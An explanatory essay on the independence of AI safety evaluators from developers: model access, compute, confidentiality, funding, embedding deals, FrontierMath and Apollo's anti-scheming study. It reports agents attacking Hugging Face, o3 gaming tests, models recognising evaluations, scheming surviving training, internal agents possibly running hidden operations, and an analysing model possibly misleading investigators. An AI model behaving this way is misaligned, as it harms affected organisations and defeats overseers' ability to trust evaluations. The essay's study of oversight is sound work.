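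Random assignment is also difficult when there are few assessors. In the second year of the Gujarat trial, the sample included 34 working audit firms, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it needed. If only three institutes were qualified and two had worked on the applicant's experiments, a random draw could pick one of those two, and excluding them would leave only one candidate. The regulator could still choose the assessor itself, which would stop the company from seeking out a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments where an assessor needs time to learn about a client. These would suit complicated technology but would also give the assessor more time to grow close to the company.

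They also thought that assessors with few competitors might protect their reputations more carefully, but warned that experience in the United States showed that concern for reputation was not enough without regulatory oversight. A regulator with only one possible assessor may also be reluctant to dismiss it, however poor its reputation becomes.

Repeat measurements are useful in a field of any size, if there is something to measure again. An engineer can sample factory smoke twice, ten days apart, and compare the results. Nobody can check in this way whether an assessor demanded enough safety margin for an accident that has never happened. Even if the data and calculations are correct, the advice on how much margin is enough still depends on the assessor.

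## What do AI safety evaluators depend on developers for?

AI safety evaluators depend on developers for access to the model, the computing power to run it, information about how the developer made and uses it, and sometimes money. An evaluator that doesn't depend on developers for one of these things may still depend on them for the others. METR, for instance, takes no money from AI companies, but it could do little to evaluate an unreleased model if they all refused it access. Evaluators often can't test an unreleased model at all without the developer's help, because it runs only on computers that the developer controls, whereas an engineer in Gujarat who doubted an auditor's reading could return to the factory and take another.

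### Access to the model

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, but gets only basic documentation. With grey-box access, the evaluator also gets partial access to the model's internals and might, for example, read its raw chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before answering) or fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). With white-box access, the evaluator can examine everything, including the training data and the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves).

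The level of access a developer grants can change an evaluator's conclusion. Suppose a model refuses to help plan a cyberattack. An evaluator with black-box access learns only that the model refused that request. One who can fine-tune the model might train it to stop refusing and find that it is skilled at hacking, which matters if criminals could steal the weights. An evaluator who can read the chain of thought might find that the model refused because it recognised the test.

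Evaluators also need access to the version of the model that the developer plans to release. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the team that later became METR tested several early versions. It could not fine-tune them and never received the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. Weaknesses in those areas had helped limit what the early versions could do in the tests. METR later asked people not to describe this work as an audit, because it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation and nobody had formally expected the results to affect the release.

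OpenAI has since shared more versions of its models with evaluators. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final release candidates. The assessors included METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes.

According to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time to test o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini than it had for an earlier model, o1. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Evaluators have to learn which instructions and tools bring out a model's full ability, so too little testing time tends to make a model look less capable than it is. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI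 denied that it was compromising on safety.

Three outside researchers also had little time to investigate after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

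A developer can also decline to invite an evaluator back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the hope of future access can influence a current evaluation, and illustrates this with an invented evaluator who fears he won't be invited back if his report is lukewarm. The worry is plausible, but this is not a documented case. In nuclear regulation, by contrast, a licensee that shuts out the assessor may not get its licence.

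### Computing

Testing a modern AI system can take a lot of computing power. Evaluators give it long tasks, such as finding a weakness in a piece of software, and repeat each task because the system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Developers usually charge by the token, but they often give evaluators free tokens.

The number of attempts matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment in 2% of attempts. The chance that an evaluator sees this at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

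| Attempts | Chance of seeing the behaviour | Cost at $10 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | $200 |
| 50 | 64% | $500 |
| 200 | 98% | $2,000 |

The figures are invented, but they show how a small allowance could lead to a reassuring report even if nobody hid anything. The cost in the last row would be $200,000 for a hundred different tasks. So a developer that limits tokens, or how fast an evaluator can use them, also limits which dangers the evaluator is likely to find.

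A developer paying to run its own model during a test does little harm, as long as the evaluator decides how many attempts to make. Free tokens become more of a problem when the evaluator comes to need them for the rest of its work. METR describes its free tokens as significant and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It could probably afford to buy tokens for released models if developers stopped supplying them. Unreleased models aren't on sale, so an evaluator can run them only with the developer's permission.

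### Information

Some of the most important safety questions are about what happens inside AI companies. In its work with OpenAI, Apollo Research is examining whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' control, and whether models have tried to do this while OpenAI staff were using them. Outsiders need training data, records of internal use and conversations with the people who ran the systems to answer these questions, because they can't answer them by talking to the finished model.

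When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it received three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). For a later review, it also drew on five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

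This access is much better than reading the public report, but Anthropic still chose which documents to share and who would answer questions. Informal conversations with staff are useful because an evaluator can't ask for a document it hasn't heard of.

#### Confidentiality

Developers share information on condition that evaluators keep it secret. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. It can now publish much more, but it still limits what its staff know and say. In February 2026 METR described six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR also tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers.

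These precautions make developers more willing to share, but they remove an informal check on developers' public claims. If a company makes a misleading claim, the METR researcher best placed to correct it may have to stay quiet until METR can publish a report.

#### Review before publication

Most agreements let the developer see a report before the public does. OpenAI's review of METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 led METR to remove some details of the assurances OpenAI had given about the model, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR listed these cuts when readers asked. He said they had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

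Readers can't see the missing text, so they have to take his word for it. METR (2026) partly remedied this problem in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It compared the full text with the public version and gave readers an outside opinion on the scope of the cuts and whether Anthropic had good reason to make them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider exercise in which developers kept more control. Each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. Some companies might not have joined without that control, but it could also let a company withhold an embarrassing fact by calling it confidential.

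### Money

METR gets most of its money from donations by foundations and individuals. It doesn't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI. The UK AI Security Institute also funds it. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The German TSO, GRS, had roughly the same amount to spend in 2015, although METR's donors may pay over several years. METR now depends on developers mostly for access and information.

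Other non-profits set different limits on the money they accept. The American evaluator Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donations were unrestricted, and neither company gave it money directly. But if those holdings are largely shares in the donors' employers, as seems likely, the donors have less to give when those companies do badly.

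Apollo Research holds that evaluators should be paid for their work. Skilled staff are expensive, and an evaluator that relies on donations can lose its income when a foundation changes its priorities. Apollo also offers a commercial monitoring product, Watcher, so it has an interest in the market for AI safety as well as in its own evaluations. The Gujarat experiment suggests that payment is most dangerous when the firm under examination chooses the assessor and sets the fee, and AI developers normally choose their own evaluators.

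The largest paid arrangement so far is between Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but it has also discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own money.

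Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators, and rules out equity in the company and financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees may be a small part of its income, but a harsh report could still damage their separate business partnership.

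Philanthropic funding can also influence what evaluators study. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many evaluators share funders from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about catastrophic AI risk, and that staff move between evaluators, funders and AI companies. He sees this as a tie to industry. It might equally push evaluators in the other direction, since donors who fear a catastrophe may prefer to fund research into catastrophes rather than, say, discrimination.

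#### Who funds the evaluations that developers cite

The broadest evidence on funding comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers listed all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. They then identified who had carried out each evaluation and traced that organisation's funders.

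Developers carried out 68% of these evaluations themselves. Outsiders carried out about 166, or just over two per system card on average. The same evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The evaluators' funding came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce.

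If one foundation funds several evaluators, they may all neglect the same subjects, just as two nuclear reviewers can rely on the same faulty measurement. But the study maps only the relationships that evaluators and funders disclose, and it doesn't show that any funder changed a result. Since developers write the system cards, a count based on them will miss any outside test that a developer chose not to cite. The count also gives a brief test the same weight as a month of work, so the 68% doesn't measure how much outsiders contribute to safety decisions.

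### Government evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) receive public money, so they don't depend on developers for funding, but they need developers' agreement to test a closed model before its release. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that CAISI has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Unlike a nuclear regulator, neither body can stop a company that refuses to cooperate.

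Government funding brings a different kind of dependence. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including possible hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so CAISI can download and examine those models without asking anyone. It may therefore find a Chinese model easier to investigate than an unreleased American one. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that CAISI was about to get a new director.

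The four bodies compare as follows in late 2026:

| Body | Money | How it gets early access | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, some government support, free tokens from developers | Agreements with individual developers | Loss of access |
| Apollo Research | Holds that evaluators should be paid for their work | Agreements with individual developers | Loss of access and, where a developer pays, of income |
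| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Developers' consent | Loss of access, changes in government policy |
| CAISI | US government | Voluntary agreements | Loss of access, changes in government policy |

The British institute is one of METR's funders and partners, so the four are not entirely separate. All of them would struggle to replace access that a developer withdrew. In Europe, the AI Act offers another route by letting the Commission request access, and developers that have signed the EU's code of practice have promised independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The code leaves "sufficient" open to interpretation.

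### Why developers limit access

Outsiders know less about a model than the people who built it, so the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessment can complement internal work but not replace it. Outsiders can confirm the developer's results, test its claims with different methods, or supply knowledge it lacks, for example about biological weapons. The Forum wants the depth of outside testing to match the risk, and suggests that a limited check may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold.

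The Forum says that assessors should receive only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it. It gives training data and model weights as examples of what a developer needs to protect. It also says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing, and that the field needs a sustainable way to fund the work.

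Hurel and colleagues explain the security worries in more detail. An evaluator might steal a model or have its password stolen. Someone could tamper with a model, learn how to get round its safeguards, or use its answers to reconstruct its abilities. An evaluator could also expose secrets by accident, or keep its access after the work has finished. Deeper access increases the potential damage. The researchers developed this list in three online workshops and consulted 39 experts in all, including people from developers and evaluators. Google supported the project, so the researchers were likely to take developers' concerns seriously.

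A small non-profit that holds several rival companies' secrets is an obvious target for attackers. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

Security is a stronger reason to keep sensitive information from leaving a developer's offices than to keep evaluators from seeing it. A developer can let evaluators work in its offices on its own computers, so they can study sensitive records without taking copies. Hurel and colleagues also suggest limiting how long access lasts and restricting it to what the task requires.

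If the developer decides what is "minimum necessary" before the work begins, it may exclude a record whose importance becomes clear only later. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this has led to disputes and redactions (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

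### The promise to embed evaluators

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September. At the end of the month, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

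Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI, in negotiations with outside reviewers, had both sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish, because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic then became more flexible. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which offers similar publication rights and employee-like access. An evaluator that wants to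 move up may therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms of three of the partnerships show how much embedding can vary:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto by Anthropic but with narrowly defined redactions |
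| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months on selected models, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to cut confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI spend six weeks on a handful of models and selected tests of how they behave | Results on released models only, after OpenAI has seen the report and requested any redactions |

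METR is to study misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour developers did not intend, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run. But Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported that OpenAI acknowledged the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work is harder to call independent assessment, because it will analyse what happens inside models during training mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work.

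Transluce's terms are the most fully described. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". The non-profit takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing and provides devices and office space. The terms also ban Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which could matter a great deal. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its users, it could not tell the public, even though evaluators are embedded partly to examine models before release. It could tell only OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

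Mowshowitz reports that under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for evidence in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused and the records were unavailable, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence when only its staff know what happened. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's agreement that Apollo could publicly explain such conditions was essential to the pilot.

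Access to staff is a sensitive subject at OpenAI. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them said publicly that they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders, and evaluators learn little from interviewing people who fear being dismissed.

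Critics quickly compared the November terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the partnerships. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and their planned work, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. On the published terms he seems right, at least for the first phase. METR's access at Anthropic is much closer to what both companies promised.

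Transluce was due to begin a six-week pilot at OpenAI in early December 2026, and they plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. During the pilot, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

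## What happens when AI evaluators do research together with developers?

Several evaluators had worked closely with developers before any company promised to embed them. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research with contributions from developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built a mathematics test called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly studied how to train models not to scheme, which means secretly pursuing aims their developers never intended. METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from its models, wrote a wider report on four companies, and investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

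These projects range from general research to the assessment of a single company's models:

| Project | Who proposed it | Who paid | Developers' power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute | Governments, philanthropists, investors and companies | Varies with the funder and the project |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | OpenAI | Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI or share the problems, but not to publish scores |
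| Study of training against scheming | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI was a partner in the study |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Anthropic | METR, with free tokens from developers | Anthropic chose what to redact from its own report |
| Frontier Risk Report | METR | METR, with free tokens from developers | Each company approved the release of its non-public information |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | METR, with free computing from OpenAI | OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information |

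### Developers' money in the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 and pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. As in the nuclear joint projects, governments and companies support one programme whose results should be useful to all of them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund has grown to £27 million, about a fifth of it (£5.6 million) from OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) were backers from the start, and Microsoft joined at the same time as OpenAI. Boston University (2025) reported that AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Anthropic as another supplier of computing.

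The institute tests models from some of the same companies. It was one of the outside assessors of OpenAI's o3, and in 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. It therefore needs these companies' goodwill for early access to models and for part of its grant fund. The grant money is probably the smaller worry because it goes to outside researchers, so the institute could still pay its own testers if OpenAI stopped contributing.

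More than 800 applicants sought money in the first round of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Institute staff called research sponsors judged the outlines, and 101 applicants then wrote full proposals with a sponsor's help. A separate panel assessed these, and a selection board then awarded 60 grants. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) explains that sponsors may not sit on the final panel because they might favour proposals they had helped to improve. The institute also considers reviewers' conflicts of interest from the first stage onward.

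OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant does not influence selection and only increases the number of approved projects the fund can afford. This is believable for the first round, because OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed the proposals. It will be harder to show in later rounds, when applicants know from the start that OpenAI is a funder and may avoid subjects the company would dislike.

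Developers could also influence the programme in less direct ways. The institute's rules allow certain funders to score applications by their own methods, but don't name those funders. A board of expert advisers guides the project's research focus. One adviser, Zico Kolter, is also on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted. The UK AI Security Institute lists his post at Carnegie Mellon University on the project's website but not his OpenAI seat, although it lists another adviser's position at Google DeepMind. Kolter's role at OpenAI is public knowledge, but applicants shouldn't have to look it up.

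Recipients own what they produce, and the project receives a licence that it can pass on to others. Limits on publication depend on the funder. Ordinary grants generally follow standard reporting rules, but companies that take venture capital through the project may have to protect commercial information, so the published rules don't guarantee that every result will be made public.

Even so, this arrangement is the least troubling. No developer supplies most of the money, the institute runs the selection, and awarding a grant for research on learning theory does not involve judging whether anyone's model is safe.

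### FrontierMath and the late disclosure

Epoch AI wanted a test made up of difficult, unpublished problems, so that the answers could not have appeared in a model's training data. It approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else, and OpenAI's consent to reveal publicly who had paid.

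Epoch asked for that consent before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI gave it only shortly before presenting o3 in December, with a score of just over 25% on the test, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. Even then, Epoch did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems did not know that OpenAI was involved. One of Epoch's contractors complained publicly in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

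Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, according to Fortune (2025). But Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. With that information, they could have decided whether to take part.

OpenAI's access to the solutions was a more serious problem than its funding. A company that has the answers can train a model on them. It can also use the test to choose between versions of a model, which tends to make the chosen version look better than it is. Epoch said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders had no way to check.

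Epoch's remedy was to hold back the solutions to 50 problems, so that it could test models on problems whose answers no developer had. OpenAI would still own these problems and see the questions. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it without running its own test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, so the gap was not evidence of cheating. The result was still useful to anyone who had assumed that the 25% applied to the model they could buy.

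Epoch also promised that, from the start of future projects, it would tell contributors and the public about sponsors and access to data. It kept OpenAI's money and accepted a further commission for harder problems. Epoch's published list of donations of $70,000 or more shows that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026. This support makes it easier for Epoch to refuse a contract that requires secrecy.

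The dispute was about a maths test, and no safety decision depended on it. But evaluators build safety tests in much the same way, so a developer that paid for one and kept the answers would gain the same advantages.

### Apollo Research's study with OpenAI

In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study of whether training can make models less likely to scheme. They built the test situations together. OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. According to OpenAI, the two organisations also tested models from Google and Anthropic.

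Apollo could not have done this alone, because only OpenAI could retrain those models. The study also relied heavily on reading the models' chain of thought, which developers often keep from outsiders. In return, OpenAI got help with a safety method from specialists in testing for scheming.

Apollo Research's joint paper with OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), reports that the training can greatly reduce the unwanted behaviour but not eliminate it. It also reports that models are increasingly able to recognise such tests, which makes the results harder to interpret. The inclusion of these limits in a joint publication is at least some evidence that OpenAI did not insist on a flattering account.

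The conflict of interest arises because Apollo also evaluates OpenAI's models, and had been one of the outside assessors of o3, one of the two models in the study. If OpenAI used the new training method on its next model and asked Apollo whether that model schemes, Apollo would be judging a method it had helped to develop and might be slow to conclude that the method had failed. Under the nuclear rule that nobody should review their own work, Apollo would have to give the assessment to staff who had no part in the study, or OpenAI would have to ask someone else.

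OpenAI also helped to build the tests, so it knows what they measure and how. If Apollo used the same tests to assess a later model, a good result could mean that OpenAI's researchers had learned, even unintentionally, how to train models that pass them. Epoch's remedy would help here too, since Apollo could keep a separate set of tests that OpenAI had never seen.

OpenAI and Apollo were open about being partners and extended the work to outsiders. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, they launched a $500,000 challenge to find more examples of scheming, proposed shared testing protocols and renewed their partnership. The renewal gave Apollo another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

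### METR's review and its own report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argues that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible future obligations under its safety policy. It published the report in October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

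Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its sabotage risk report, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains. This let METR judge the full argument, including the parts the public could not see. METR took no payment for the review, as with its other risk assessments.

Both sets of reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it. METR also said that it had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

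Anthropic wrote the argument, so it also decided which dangers to discuss and what would count as evidence. A reviewer can find a weak step in such an argument but is less likely to notice a danger it leaves out. METR recognised this and called for outsiders to do their own assessments as well, perhaps with different ideas of what could go wrong.

METR has since made its reviews easier to follow. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a revised version from March, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. It did the same for a report on the risks of automated AI research. Readers can therefore see how METR's opinion changed when Anthropic changed its text. But if the company revises a report to satisfy its reviewer, the reviewer is then partly judging its own suggestions.

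The Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, came closer to the outside assessment that METR had called for. METR set the framework itself, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received information about how the companies used those models internally. A law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped METR structure and negotiate the agreements, so METR did not have to accept whatever terms each company's lawyers drafted.

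METR concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to set up a small operation without people's knowledge. The companies could stop METR from releasing particular non-public facts, but this evidently didn't prevent it from publishing a worrying conclusion about them. Readers can't tell how much stronger the case might have looked with the missing evidence.

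Working with four companies at once also protected METR more than an agreement with a single company would have. If one had withdrawn, METR could have continued with the other three, and the missing company's absence would have been easy to notice.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators were two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, who was on contract to METR.

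#### Questions and evidence

METR had already published a list of questions that an independent investigation of this kind should answer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) says that six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled ones on the list. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The question was reasonable, though the answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to a test that other people had designed.

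The agreement left out several subjects that matter at least as much for safety:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- how the behaviour had arisen in training;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- whether its own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded related events inside the company before and after the attack. It gave reasons for both dates, and Hugging Face's account supports the end date. Because of these limits, the investigators could explain what had happened to Hugging Face but could not say whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

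OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in draft reports that the data might be incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, which it had found with a much simpler and broader search. To check this larger set, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to identify which agent had written each one. They concluded that the set included the agents that had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

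This is probably the best independent checking in any of the six projects, because the investigators didn't simply accept OpenAI's assurance that the data were complete. Being able to publish the gaps also seems to have helped them, since the company could avoid an embarrassing caveat by supplying better data.

They had less access than METR thinks such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data. The three could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems themselves. They did speak to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

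OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis and, on request, raised the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without this help, three people could not have examined so many long transcripts in six days. But they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models under investigation, to read the transcripts. They found that it often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

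A nuclear reviewer who uses the licensee's computer code takes a similar risk, but the code is not itself under investigation. A model from another developer would have been a more independent tool, although OpenAI might have refused to let a rival's model process its confidential information.

#### Redactions and relationships

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The public report states at the top that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

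OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers can't see a change in emphasis the way they can see a redaction, but it can matter as much in a 91-page report, because many will read only the opening.

Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions. Their concern resembles that of Bak-Coleman's hypothetical evaluator, who worried about being invited back.

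They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell from the disclosure which passages would have been different. Someone outside the relationship would have to compare the drafts to find out.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR and Redwood had not seen it before publication or checked its claims, though a reader might assume they had endorsed it because it drew partly on the outside investigation. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report did not include the exact instructions it had given the agents.

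### What public disagreement can prove

Each of these evaluators said more than what the developer wanted to hear. Epoch declined to vouch for OpenAI's score and later published a lower one. METR questioned some of Anthropic's evidence and reached an uncomfortable conclusion about four companies. Apollo reported that a method it had developed with OpenAI did not fully work. If developers had complete control, they would probably have prevented these statements.

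METR doesn't appear to have lost access because of its critical findings, either. Two months after the Frontier Risk Report, OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and by November both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to embed METR.

But a company may tolerate, or even welcome, mild criticism, because a review that found nothing wrong would convince few people. Suppose an evaluator under a developer's influence would publish mild criticism 60% of the time, and a fully independent one 90% of the time. A reader who initially put the chance of independence at 50% should raise it to only 60% after seeing mild criticism. A finding serious enough to delay a release would be much stronger evidence of independence. If 2% of influenced evaluators and 20% of independent ones would publish such a finding, the same reader should raise the estimate from 50% to 91%.

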